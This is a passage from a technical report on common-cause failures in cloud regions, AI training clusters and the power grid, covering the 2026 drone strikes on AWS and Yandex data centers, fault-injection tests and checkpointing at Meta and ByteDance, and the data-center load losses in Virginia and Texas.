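AWS physically separates the zones in each region but keeps them within 100 kilometers of one another, Fortune (2026) reports. That is usually far enough to keep a fire or a failed transformer from affecting more than one zone. In March 2026, Iran retaliated against US and Israeli attacks with missiles and drones aimed at Israel and the Gulf states. Distances of this size did little to keep those strikes from threatening several of the area's data centers at once.

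On March 1, AWS said that "objects" had struck a data center in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By the next day, two zones there had no power, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid Iran strikes* (2026). AWS then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain, according to the status messages collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

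So two of the three zones in the UAE failed together. AWS said at first that the third was operating normally, but some services there had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. In another of its summaries, AWS described a similar, earlier incident in a European region, where a power failure in one zone caused errors in all of them, partly through the shared software that manages virtual servers. Zones can therefore depend on each other even though they are in separate buildings.

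In Bahrain the zones failed about a month apart. AWS first advised customers to use the other zones in the same region, but within a day it urged them to leave the Middle East regions altogether. Most had left by April, when the disruption of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. Customers who had only switched zones within Bahrain then lost service. In September, AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026)).

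Greater distance does not necessarily help against an opponent who chooses the targets. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centers owned by Yandex, an internet company, within about four days. The three sites are in separate provinces, much farther apart than the zones of an AWS region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that two of the sites shut down completely. Yandex said that several modules at the third were out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

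The strikes also hit sites used for AI computing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that all three of Yandex's supercomputers were at the struck sites and that Russia could not easily replace their Nvidia chips. It is unclear how many of the chips survived.

Operators can still treat zones as roughly independent when they plan for ordinary accidents. For a war, the share of failures attributed to a shared cause in the beta model from the first section should be much larger. That estimate should also rise after the first strike, because an attack on one zone makes an attack on another more likely. The customers who left Bahrain in March acted on that reasoning and kept their data.

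Surviving the loss of a zone also requires spare capacity. If a region has *n* equal zones and must carry its full load after losing *k* of them, each zone can normally use at most (*n* − *k*)/*n* of its capacity. With three zones, preparing to lose one means leaving a third of the machines idle, and preparing to lose two means leaving two-thirds idle, which would be extremely expensive with AI chips. An AI company might sensibly keep copies of its data in a distant region and accept that it could not continue all its work there at once. A law requiring its data to stay in the country may rule this out.

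Companies can rehearse losing several sites, as could happen in a war. In one DiRT exercise, Google brought down several data-center clusters, infrastructure hubs and offices without notice, and Krishnan says that teams resolved most of the scenarios "painlessly". But the sites were undamaged, and Google could switch them back on. A drill that assumes the sites will return within a week doesn't test whether customers have copies of data that would be permanently lost if the sites were destroyed.

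### When a live test is worth the risk

DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue. Krishnan gives no figures for the losses or for the outages that the program prevented, so outsiders cannot calculate whether it has paid for itself. The public evidence that it works is a list of problems it found, from people who helped run it. The list is fairly convincing because many of the problems would have been embarrassing to publish. Still, Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions" when it hit the eastern United States in 2012, about six years after DiRT began.

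A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of causing a one-hour outage, for an expected cost of three minutes. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause a 14-hour outage once every 20 years. Fixing the fault would then save an average of

0.10 × (1/20) × 14 hours ≈ 4 minutes a year

The test would pay for itself in about nine months. If the fault would cause an outage only once in 200 years, the test would take about seven years to pay for itself, and by then the company may have replaced the system. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to know in advance because the engineers are looking for faults that nobody has recorded.

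The calculation also treats an hour of planned outage as equal to an hour of unplanned outage, which makes the test look more harmful than it is. Google schedules DiRT when the right people are available, and they know what they have just broken. Facebook's engineers had to work out the cause while their tools were down. But a test can set off a failure that its organizers cannot reverse. If AWS had cut off DynamoDB across Northern Virginia for two hours as a drill, EC2 might well have collapsed as it did in the real outage, when restoring DynamoDB did not end the collapse.

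This is a good reason to start with tests that don't affect customers, such as cutting off repair tools or a few test clusters, and to use a large test environment for failures that might not be reversible. Wider live tests make most sense where a copy would differ too much from the real system and engineers have already shown they can stop the test. It also matters who is harmed. Google's employees may lose an afternoon of work when it disconnects its own offices, but a cloud company that breaks a shared service may interrupt a hospital that never agreed to take part.

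## Deliberate faults in AI training clusters

A company that deliberately causes a fault in its own training cluster is much less likely to disrupt a hospital's services, because the cluster is usually training the company's own model. But the company can lose a lot of training progress, since thousands of linked chips may stop when one fails.

### Why one failed chip stops the others

A cluster trains a model in short, synchronized steps. In each step, every graphics processing unit (GPU, the most common kind of AI chip) computes its share of an update to the model. The GPUs then exchange their results, and none can continue until the exchange is complete, so if one fails, the others wait. In the usual design, the operators then have to replace the faulty machine and restart the whole job.

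The job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and its place in the training data. After a failure, it restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since then.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job ran on 16,384 GPUs and stopped about every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes:

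3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

Network links alone could cause this many failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, the first link failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come in less than half an hour.

Meta's hardware has since become more reliable, at least in one recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for that job. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would be interrupted about every 50 minutes if each server holds eight GPUs. Yet they give 18 minutes for a cluster of that size, calling it an estimate in one place and production data in another. They do not explain why this rate is higher, but it could still be right, since a cluster spread over several buildings may have more ways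 to fail.

### How often to save

John Young published a standard formula for the time between checkpoints in 1974. Let *δ* be the time that training stops for each save, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between saves. Saving then takes up about *δ*/*T* of the cluster's time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up about *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when

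*T* = √(2*δM*)

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that a common way of saving stopped training for about 13 seconds on 16,384 GPUs. With that value for *δ*, the formula gives:

| Average time between failures | Best time between saves | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 9 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 12% |

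These losses do not include the time to restart the job. ByteDance's own system, ByteRobust, copies the data while the GPUs keep computing, which reduced the pause to about 0.02 seconds. If failures come every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is then under 9 seconds. A training step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest jobs, so such a job might as well save after every step.

Failures often come from the same machines, contrary to the assumption in Young's formula that they arrive independently at a steady rate. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of cluster failures, separates random failures from systematic ones and cites earlier work in which a small share of servers caused most of the systematic failures. A job that restarts on one of these servers may soon fail again.

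Suppose ten failures come in a quick burst every five hours. The average is still one every 30 minutes, so the formula still gives a saving interval of 3.6 minutes. But saving about every 11 minutes would be better between bursts, and during a burst nearly all the lost time goes to restarts, which no saving schedule can shorten.

The formula also assumes that the latest checkpoint survives the failure. ByteRobust keeps a copy of each machine's checkpoint in the memory of a machine outside its working group. These groups are based on how the software divides up the model, so machines in different groups may still share a network switch or a power line. A fault there could make both copies unavailable, and the job would then need an older copy from remote storage, if that storage was still working.

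### What the failure records can show

Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs. Storage problems, such as full disks and errors in the shared file system, made up about 9%. In another 10%, the job hung without an error message. Engineers also restarted jobs on purpose 9,582 times to change the code or data, so a schedule of deliberate faults based only on hardware failures would leave out a large share of the stops.

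Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. GPU memory caused 23% of them, software bugs 7%, and switches or cables 5%, while cooling caused only two interruptions.

That may understate the effect of cooling, because the list gives one cause for each interruption. If a hall became too warm and several memory chips failed over the following week, the list might show several memory failures and no cooling problem. Heat has some effect, since Meta's Llama 3 engineers noticed that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day as midday temperatures affected the GPUs. A faulty switch can also disconnect many servers and still count as one interruption. These records help estimate how often a job will stop, but they can hide a common-cause failure.

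One shared cause that Meta did identify was a bug in the firmware (built-in software) of its storage drives, which prevented them from saving new data. Replacing a drive with another of the same model would not remove the bug.

Silent data errors are even harder to trace. A chip computes a wrong answer without reporting a fault, and the error spreads to every other GPU when they exchange results at the end of the step. The next checkpoint may save the error too. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems, including silent errors, to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance.

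When standard tests fail to find the faulty machine, ByteDance reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. In an example with 24 machines, engineers form six groups of four and note which group produces the error. They then regroup the machines and repeat the test. The faulty machine is the one that was in the failing group both times. With two faulty machines, the same procedure could leave four candidates. Wan and colleagues say that usually only one machine is faulty, but a bad batch of chips could well produce two.

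Diagnostic tools can cause problems. At ByteDance, running Nvidia's tool removed a limit that engineers had set on the GPUs' clock speed, and training then slowed unexpectedly.

### Simulated switch failures at ByteDance

ByteDance keeps a few tested machines on standby to replace those that fail. To decide how many, Wan and colleagues assume that failures are "typically independent" and estimate the largest number of machines likely to fail together on 99% of days. That number is four for a job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each.

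A failed switch can take 32 machines offline at once. Such a loss would almost never happen if machines failed independently, so Wan and colleagues added switch failures to their experiments separately, with a fixed weight of 1%. They simulated losing one to four machines, or every machine behind a switch, and measured how long the job took to resume. On average, it resumed up to 10.9 times faster with standby machines than when the whole job went back into the queue.

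This is strong evidence that standby machines help when one server fails, but much weaker evidence about switches, because the switch failure counts for only 1% of the average. Like Ford's model, the simulation covered only shared parts that someone had already recorded.

### A deliberate failure on 98,000 GPUs

In the largest experiment, Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas, each of which trained a complete copy of the model on different data. If one replica fails, the other 11 can keep training while it restarts, copies the current model from a healthy replica, and rejoins.

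The engineers then deliberately killed one replica. They expected the other 11 to pause for about a minute and a half, but the pause lasted about three minutes. A software bug caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a program that prevents sudden changes in the cluster's power use caused another 45. The failure had triggered that program by making all the GPUs wait at once.

The recovery software had a hidden dependency on a power-control program. It had to wait for that program, which was working correctly, and the engineers apparently did not expect this before the test. They have since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the delay, but have not yet been able to repeat the test.

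The published efficiency estimate seems to assume that both fixes work. It uses a total pause of three minutes per failure. In the test, the initial pause took that long by itself, and the replica's return added about 100 seconds. The benefit also depends on how often the cluster fails. If a full restart or repair takes 10 minutes, the share of time left for training is:

| Failure every | Whole job restarts | One replica restarts, 3-minute pause | One replica restarts, pause as measured |
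|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 90% |

These figures leave out the work that a fully restarted job has to repeat. The new method is better in every row, but by much less if the rate from Meta's 32,000-GPU job is the right one.

The test was also limited to one replica. If the replicas were spread evenly across the buildings, a power cut in one building would disable three. A fault that stopped all 12 would leave no healthy replica to copy from, and the job would have to use its checkpoint in remote storage, which Meta saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Engineers killed three replicas at once in a smaller experiment on 256 GPUs, but they did so to check the accuracy of the trained model. That experiment could not show how the buildings' network or power supply would respond.

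### Faults that cross from hardware to software

Operators normally test the parts of a new kind of server one at a time before putting it into use. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was enough. Three of the four authors work at Meta. The team mapped how a fault could spread through three server platforms, from the hardware to the firmware, then to the software that diagnoses faults and the software that arranges repairs. Standard test plans with 233 to 459 tests covered only 20% to 25% of the mapped paths.

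On the oldest platform, 49% of 72,550 repair tickets involved more than one of the four layers. Tickets that involved all four took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one. These figures may not be exact, since one path reportedly appears in 80,493 tickets, more than the stated total.

Kulkarni and colleagues then injected four faults into real hardware from the newest platform:

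- **Network card errors.** The firmware did not report them, but a separate health check noticed that the error count was too high.
- **A circuit board fault.** It made some sensors disappear. The health check looked only for bad readings and raised no alarm about missing ones.
- **A coolant leak and an overheating GPU, signaled together.** The diagnostic software treated them as two separate faults and recommended two repairs.
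- **A false temperature alarm.** The monitoring software accepted it without comparing it with the actual temperature.

The leak test supports the suspicion that failure records can hide shared causes. If the software files a leak and the resulting heat as unrelated faults, anyone who later counts the tickets will probably treat them as unrelated too. But the engineers injected only the two signals and did not spill any coolant, so the test cannot show what else a real leak would damage.

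The paper also presents a program for choosing tests, which reached all the mapped paths in 9 to 12 simulated tests. Choosing cross-layer tests at random typically took 11 to 14 on the two platforms where the researchers tried it, so most of the benefit comes simply from crossing layers. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the maps leave out failures nobody has seen yet, including those caused by manufacturing defects that many parts share but that look like separate failures.

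Experiments on silent errors have a similar limit. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes simulating permanent chip defects in training runs, with at most one defect at a time, on the grounds that multiple defects rarely interact at realistic rates. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes injecting errors at higher rates than those reported for large clusters, to get results in a practical time. These approaches can help engineers learn how an error spreads through a model, but they cannot show how often a bad batch of chips would affect a real cluster.

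### Power swings and worn equipment

The synchronized steps also make a cluster's power demand swing. GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they compute. When an Nvidia H100 pauses to exchange results, its power use falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). These changes would largely average out if the GPUs worked on unrelated jobs, but in a single training job they happen together.

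*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) includes an estimate of the size of the swing. A GPU that uses 700 watts while computing and 100 while idle, fed by a power supply that is 90% efficient, changes the demand on the grid by

(700 − 100) / 0.9 ≈ 667 watts

For 100,000 GPUs, that is 66.7 megawatts. The swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds.

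The timing of power changes matters as well as their size. A generator's rotating shaft can twist back and forth, and power changes near its natural twisting frequency can make the twisting worse. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that sudden steps in demand can endanger generators in this way. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that grid monitors have linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second, though measurements from the newest data centers were not public.

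There are also signs of physical damage, according to a Business Standard article by Malik that draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, and others said operators sometimes had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. Several people described broken cranks on small gas engines. One unnamed person said turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had cracked, and xAI's parent company did not respond to requests for comment. The head of a company that supplies hydrogen for fuel cells reported cracked turbines at smaller data centers in Britain.

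Many of the people quoted sell equipment that would reduce the problem, and the article does not give the number of batteries or turbines affected. But the wear is probably real, because there are similar reports from several countries, though nobody outside the industry can tell how common it is.

Operators can smooth power demand by giving GPUs extra calculations during the pauses, as the software in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) does, but this wastes electricity. If several jobs share a site, operators can also start them a few seconds apart so that their swings in demand partly cancel, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes. This does not help when one job occupies the whole cluster.

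Batteries can smooth demand without wasting as much electricity, but constant charging and discharging wears them out. The same batteries may also have to keep the servers running during a power cut. If a year of training has halved their capacity, they will run the servers for only about half as long. An operator who tested the backup system only when the batteries were new could easily miss that backup power depends on the training schedule.

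A failed job changes power demand because thousands of GPUs stop at once and later restart. Deliberately stopping a large job therefore also tests the generators and batteries, and perhaps the equipment of other customers on the same grid.

### Live clusters and replicas

Injecting an ordinary fault into a live cluster is fairly cheap. Meta's three-minute pause on 98,304 GPUs used about 4,900 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A job of this size would probably suffer a similar failure within the hour anyway. Reserving the cluster for an experiment costs much more, about $200,000 an hour at the same price.

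Engineers cannot easily reverse some faults. A silent error can spoil a model long before anyone notices it, and a badly timed power swing might crack a turbine. Security exercises can also cause lasting damage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government fund exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI companies' systems. For exercises that involve tampering with a model, they recommend isolated test clusters and replicas of the training process, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They acknowledge that this makes the exercises less realistic, and they are not confident that test systems are realistic enough.

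Meta's experience supports both their preference and their doubt. Its engineers built an emulator that imitates a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors, and found that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later took the same time. But the emulator does not run the real GPU code, and the engineers found the delay from the power-control program only on the real cluster.

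A small replica made of real GPUs can also mislead, because setup time can grow faster than the number of GPUs. Meta took 17 seconds to set up the connections between 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. An engineer who tested the smaller cluster and assumed that the time would grow in proportion to the number of GPUs would have expected only about 100 seconds.

Few drills on whole clusters have been published. Meta appears to have published the only account of a deliberate failure on a training cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, and its engineers ran the test once, for a short time. Other companies may run similar tests without publishing them. Kulkarni and colleagues could not take production platforms offline, so they used hardware still being prepared for service.

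The riskier tests are probably best run when a cluster is new and has no valuable job to lose, although they can miss faults that develop as the batteries age and operators change the software. Later, operators could run small drills when a failure has already interrupted a job, much as ByteDance saves its less urgent code changes for the next interruption, when the job has to restart anyway. For example, they could block the nearest copy of the checkpoint to see whether the job can recover from another one.

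## Simulated voltage dips in Texas and lost data-center load in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) power line in Virginia. Over the next 82 seconds the line short-circuited six times, and data centers in the area switched about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid to their own backup power, which the grid's operators had not expected. The incident showed that the grid depends on data centers staying connected.

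### Three dips in a minute

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, studied the event and talked to the data centers' owners. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the utility's protective equipment worked correctly. Each short circuit, or fault, lasted at most 66 milliseconds before the equipment cut off the line. The equipment then switched the line back on automatically, because many faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another one.

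During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over instantly. A battery-powered UPS usually returns the demand to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses it only for a moment. Some sites instead have a flywheel that keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts, and someone typically has to switch those sites back to the grid by hand.

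NERC also learned that some data centers count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three within one minute, staying there until someone reconnects them manually. NERC (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out" in slides about the event. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

The rule makes sense for each owner, because several dips in quick succession suggest that the grid is in trouble, and a diesel generator can run much longer than a battery. But many sites had a similar rule and were exposed to the same dips, so they all reached the count of three at the same time. The utility's automatic reclosing thus unintentionally triggered them all to disconnect from the grid at once.

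A shared setting can make a much larger loss of load likely without changing the average loss. Suppose 30 data centers use 100 MW each, and each has a 50% chance of leaving the grid after a fault. If they respond independently, the grid loses 1,500 MW of load on average, usually between about 950 and 2,050 MW, and the chance that all 30 leave is about one in a billion. If a shared setting makes them all stay or leave together, the grid loses either nothing or 3,000 MW, with equal probability, and never the 1,500 MW that an operator who knew only the average would prepare for.

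The dependency stayed hidden because the utility's engineers knew the reclosing schedule and the data-center owners knew their own counters, but apparently nobody had compared the two. A tabletop exercise with both groups could have revealed it without a computer model, if someone had asked what happens at the third dip.

### Why losing demand raises frequency and voltage

American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), which is set by the speed of the generators. When demand suddenly falls, steam and water keep pushing the turbines as hard as before, and the surplus power makes the generators spin faster. The initial rate of change is

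d*f*/d*t* = *f* × (*P*ᵢₙ − *P*ₒᵤₜ) / 2*E*

where *f* is the frequency, *P*ᵢₙ the mechanical power that drives the generators, *P*ₒᵤₜ the electrical power that customers draw, and *E* the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Suppose a small grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds and loses 3,000 MW of demand. The frequency then starts to rise by

60 × 3,000 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.45 Hz per second

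until automatic controls reduce generation. On a grid that stores five times as much energy, the same loss would raise it by only 0.09 Hz per second. If the frequency goes too high, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and the grid may then have too little power instead of too much.

The Virginia data centers are on the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the eastern half of the continent. When their load was lost in 2024, the frequency there peaked at 60.047 Hz. Texas has a much smaller grid of its own. ERCOT (2025), the state's grid operator, reported that about 1,560 MW of demand disappeared in West Texas on December 7, 2022, after several faults, one of which lasted unusually long because a breaker failed. The loss was almost the same size as Virginia's, but the frequency reached 60.235 Hz, about five times as far above 60 Hz. Generators supplying 112 MW also disconnected.

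Voltage rises for a separate reason. Power loses some voltage on its way down a line, by approximately

(*RP* + *XQ*) / *V*

where *P* is the power the customers use, *Q* is the reactive power they draw (power that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields), *V* is the voltage, and *R* and *X* describe the line. Utilities install capacitors near large customers to supply the reactive power locally, which keeps *Q* small and the voltage up.

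Capacitors that stay connected after customers disconnect can raise the voltage above normal. For example, a line might have *R* = 0.01 and *X* = 0.1, measured as fractions of normal values, and serve customers with *P* = 1 and *Q* = 0.3. If capacitors supply all the reactive power, the line loses 1% of its voltage. Once the customers disconnect, *P* is zero and the capacitors push 0.3 back into the line, so *Q* is −0.3 and the voltage at the far end is 3% above normal. In 2024 the voltage rose to as much as 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitors to bring it down.

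### ERCOT's simulated faults

ERCOT simulated a larger loss to see how it would affect its grid. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) presented the results in May. The simulation tested how many data centers and other large customers would fail to ride through a fault. ERCOT (2026) defines ride-through as a facility's ability to stay connected during brief, normal disturbances in voltage or frequency.

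The analysts started with a model of the Texas grid in 2028, with high renewable output and low demand, and adjusted it for expected changes in transmission lines and power plants. The model included about 20,000 MW of demand from large customers, of which about 3,900 MW came from eight facilities proposed for connection before July 2026. The analysts then simulated a three-phase fault, in which all three of a line's conductors short-circuit together, at 137 points on the 345 kV network and 10 on the 138 kV network. In every simulation, the protective equipment removed the fault normally.

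They compared the lost demand with a limit of 3,200 MW, above which ERCOT thinks the frequency might become unstable. Four groups of facilities could exceed it:

| Group | Main location | Approved capacity | Demand that disconnects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North Central Texas | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW | 89% |
| 2 | North Central Texas | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW | 89% |
| 3 | West Texas | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW | 94% |
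| 4 | West Texas | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW | 96% |

The groups' capacities add up to about 25,000 MW, which is more than the combined capacity of all the large customers in the study. Some facilities must therefore belong to more than one group, so one can't add the four losses together.

None of the groups was using more than 3,200 MW at the time. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) assumes that every facility runs at its full approved capacity. But if all its facilities ran at the same level, each group would reach the limit at only 54% to 59% of that capacity.

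According to *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026), ERCOT tracks the groups' consumption and is preparing plans with the transmission companies. If a group seems likely to pass 3,200 MW, ERCOT may restrict it. An AI company in West Texas could then have to use less electricity partly because of nearby companies' UPS settings, which it may know nothing about.

A facility that can ride through a dip may still count against the limit, because it loses grid power if the faulty line is its only connection, however good its UPS is. ERCOT's preliminary approach is to subtract such a facility's load from the limit if it is smaller than 1,000 MW. For example, if a fault would directly disconnect an 800 MW data center, the surrounding facilities that cannot ride through a dip could total only 2,400 MW.

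### How far to trust the simulation

The exact results are uncertain, even though they are given to four digits. In slides published by CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of grid engineers, ERCOT had warned that similar dips caused very different drops in demand at electronic loads such as data centers. It said current models did not capture this, possibly because some of the facilities' protection systems were not visible.

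The main conclusion does not depend on exact results, though, because the smallest of the four losses would still exceed 3,200 MW if the model overstated it by 2,200 MW. Plenty of evidence also shows that large electronic loads in Texas disconnect during ordinary faults. The Miami Herald reported that ERCOT had identified at least 26 cases since 2023 in which data centers or cryptocurrency miners abruptly disconnected from the grid.

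Two assumptions make the results look worse than present conditions. The simulation uses three-phase faults, which are more severe than most real ones, and it assumes that each customer uses all of its approved capacity, which few do at once. But each run simulated only one fault, and in Virginia most of the demand stayed connected through the first two faults. The model therefore would not have reproduced the 2024 event even if it had included the dip counters. Adding the reclosing sequence would improve the simulation, provided that ERCOT knows which sites count dips.

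### July 22, 2026

Data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid again at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, in much greater numbers than before. A similar event on February 17, 2025 had removed about 1,500 MW of load from the grid, about the same as in 2024. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, called the 2026 event the largest such event it had experienced.

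*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the event from PJM's side, and the local utility, Dominion Energy, presented its own preliminary findings alongside Wharton's. A wire had pulled free from its metal sleeve, apparently because workers had not tightened some bolts correctly and the sleeve had overheated. Protective equipment cleared the fault and every failed reclosing within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. As in 2024, the data centers left the grid even though this equipment worked as designed.

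Published figures for the lost demand differ. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, put it at about 3,000 MW, as did Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, while PJM gives about 3,800 MW. The measurements behind PJM's figure explain most of the gap:

| What PJM or Dominion measured | Lost demand |
|---|---|
| First wave of data centers | 2,970 MW |
| Second wave of data centers | 1,099 MW |
| Fall in demand in Dominion's area | 3,869 MW |
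| Fall in demand across all of PJM | 3,779 MW |

The lower figure matches the first wave alone, and 3,800 MW is the total. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, somewhat more than either measured fall in demand. Some sites may have returned to the grid before the second wave, but neither company explains the difference.

The voltage dips affected many sites directly, which was a common-cause failure in the terms of the first section. It became a cascading failure when, according to PJM, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage and made more data centers disconnect.

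This is plausible, but the published times do not fit it well. Dominion puts the second wave at 7:57:40, but in PJM's readings total demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45. The companies' meters may run on different clocks or average over different periods. The second wave also came only ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so the timing alone does not establish whether those sites reacted to high voltage or to another dip. Dominion would need to determine which it was in its final analysis, because the two causes have different remedies.

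The grid survived without serious trouble. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM reduced generation to bring the imbalance back within its permitted range in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. Capacitors switched off automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. But the lost load exceeded the 3,200 MW that ERCOT considers safe for Texas.

### What the 2024 finding had changed

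NERC published its review of the first event in January 2025. Among other things, it advised grid companies to consider the possible loss of data centers when they set up automatic reclosing. A comparison of NERC's recordings from 2024 with Dominion's timeline from 2026 suggests that this advice had made little difference to the line that failed:

| What the equipment did | Seconds after the first fault, 2024 | Seconds after the first fault, 2026 |
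|---|---|---|
| Both ends reconnected at once | 0.5 | Under 1 |
| One end reconnected | 16 | 16 |
| The other end reconnected | 21 | 21 |
| One end tried again | 76 | 76 |
| The other end tried again | 82 | 81 |

So the second failure began with nearly the same sequence of dips as the first. Neither PJM nor Dominion has attributed the second event to the counters. Wharton attributes it more generally to the data centers' ride-through performance. Dominion records the first wave of load loss eight seconds after the third dip and three seconds after the fourth. That timing is consistent with a three-dip limit if the meters lagged slightly, but it does not prove that such a limit caused the loss.

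If the counters were responsible, the utility could have avoided the problem with a timer that allowed no more than two dips in any minute. The third dip would have to come more than a minute after the first, and the last two attempts more than a minute after the middle two. A line with a brief fault would usually still return to service at once, because the utility would still make the immediate attempt. A line with a longer fault would stay out of service about 45 seconds longer than it does now.

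Changing timers on lines near large data centers would not help sites with stricter counters or with flywheels, and Dominion may have had good reasons to keep its settings. But the change seems a small burden compared with the risk, and there is no public explanation of why the old sequence was still in use two years later.

Some things had improved since 2024. Customers moved their demand back to the grid within 30 minutes in 2026, whereas most of it stayed off for hours in 2024. PJM's operators also knew what kind of event it was. On July 16, six days before the failure, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centers by the end of the year, but no NERC standard applied to the data centers on the day of the event.

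Meanwhile the number of data centers had grown. Dominion gives maximum demands of about 4,250 MW for the sites in Loudoun County and 2,190 MW for those in Prince William County, the two areas where data centers disconnected from the grid. The 3,800 MW lost would be about 59% of their combined maximum demand, so a larger loss appears possible, though the two areas may not reach their maximums at the same time.

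### The 25,504 MW that models could not predict

In September 2025, NERC asked grid companies how they handled large customers. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that the responses included 33,282 MW of data centers already in operation. For 25,504 MW of that, or 77%, the companies' modeling tools could not predict how the sites would behave during a disturbance.

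Suppose a simulated fault causes a voltage dip at data centers that use 4,000 MW, and the analyst has no usable model for 77% of that load, or about 3,080 MW. Even if all the well-understood sites stay connected, the real loss could be anywhere from zero to 3,080 MW. The software will still produce a single number, because the analyst has to enter some setting for every site, but that number will mostly reflect the analyst's guess.

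Neither more runs nor a better computer reduces this kind of uncertainty. Ford could send its suppliers a questionnaire, but a grid company may need settings that the data center's owner chose, a contractor programmed, and the UPS manufacturer considers confidential. ERCOT began collecting such information in June 2025 with a survey of sites of 75 MW or more, according to its *Large Electronic Load (LEL) Interim Voltage Ride Through Assessment* (2025).

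NERC responded to the answers with its highest level of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on May 4. It found that grid companies generally lacked sufficient processes for dealing with the risks of "computational loads", which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers. It listed seven "Essential Actions" for them:

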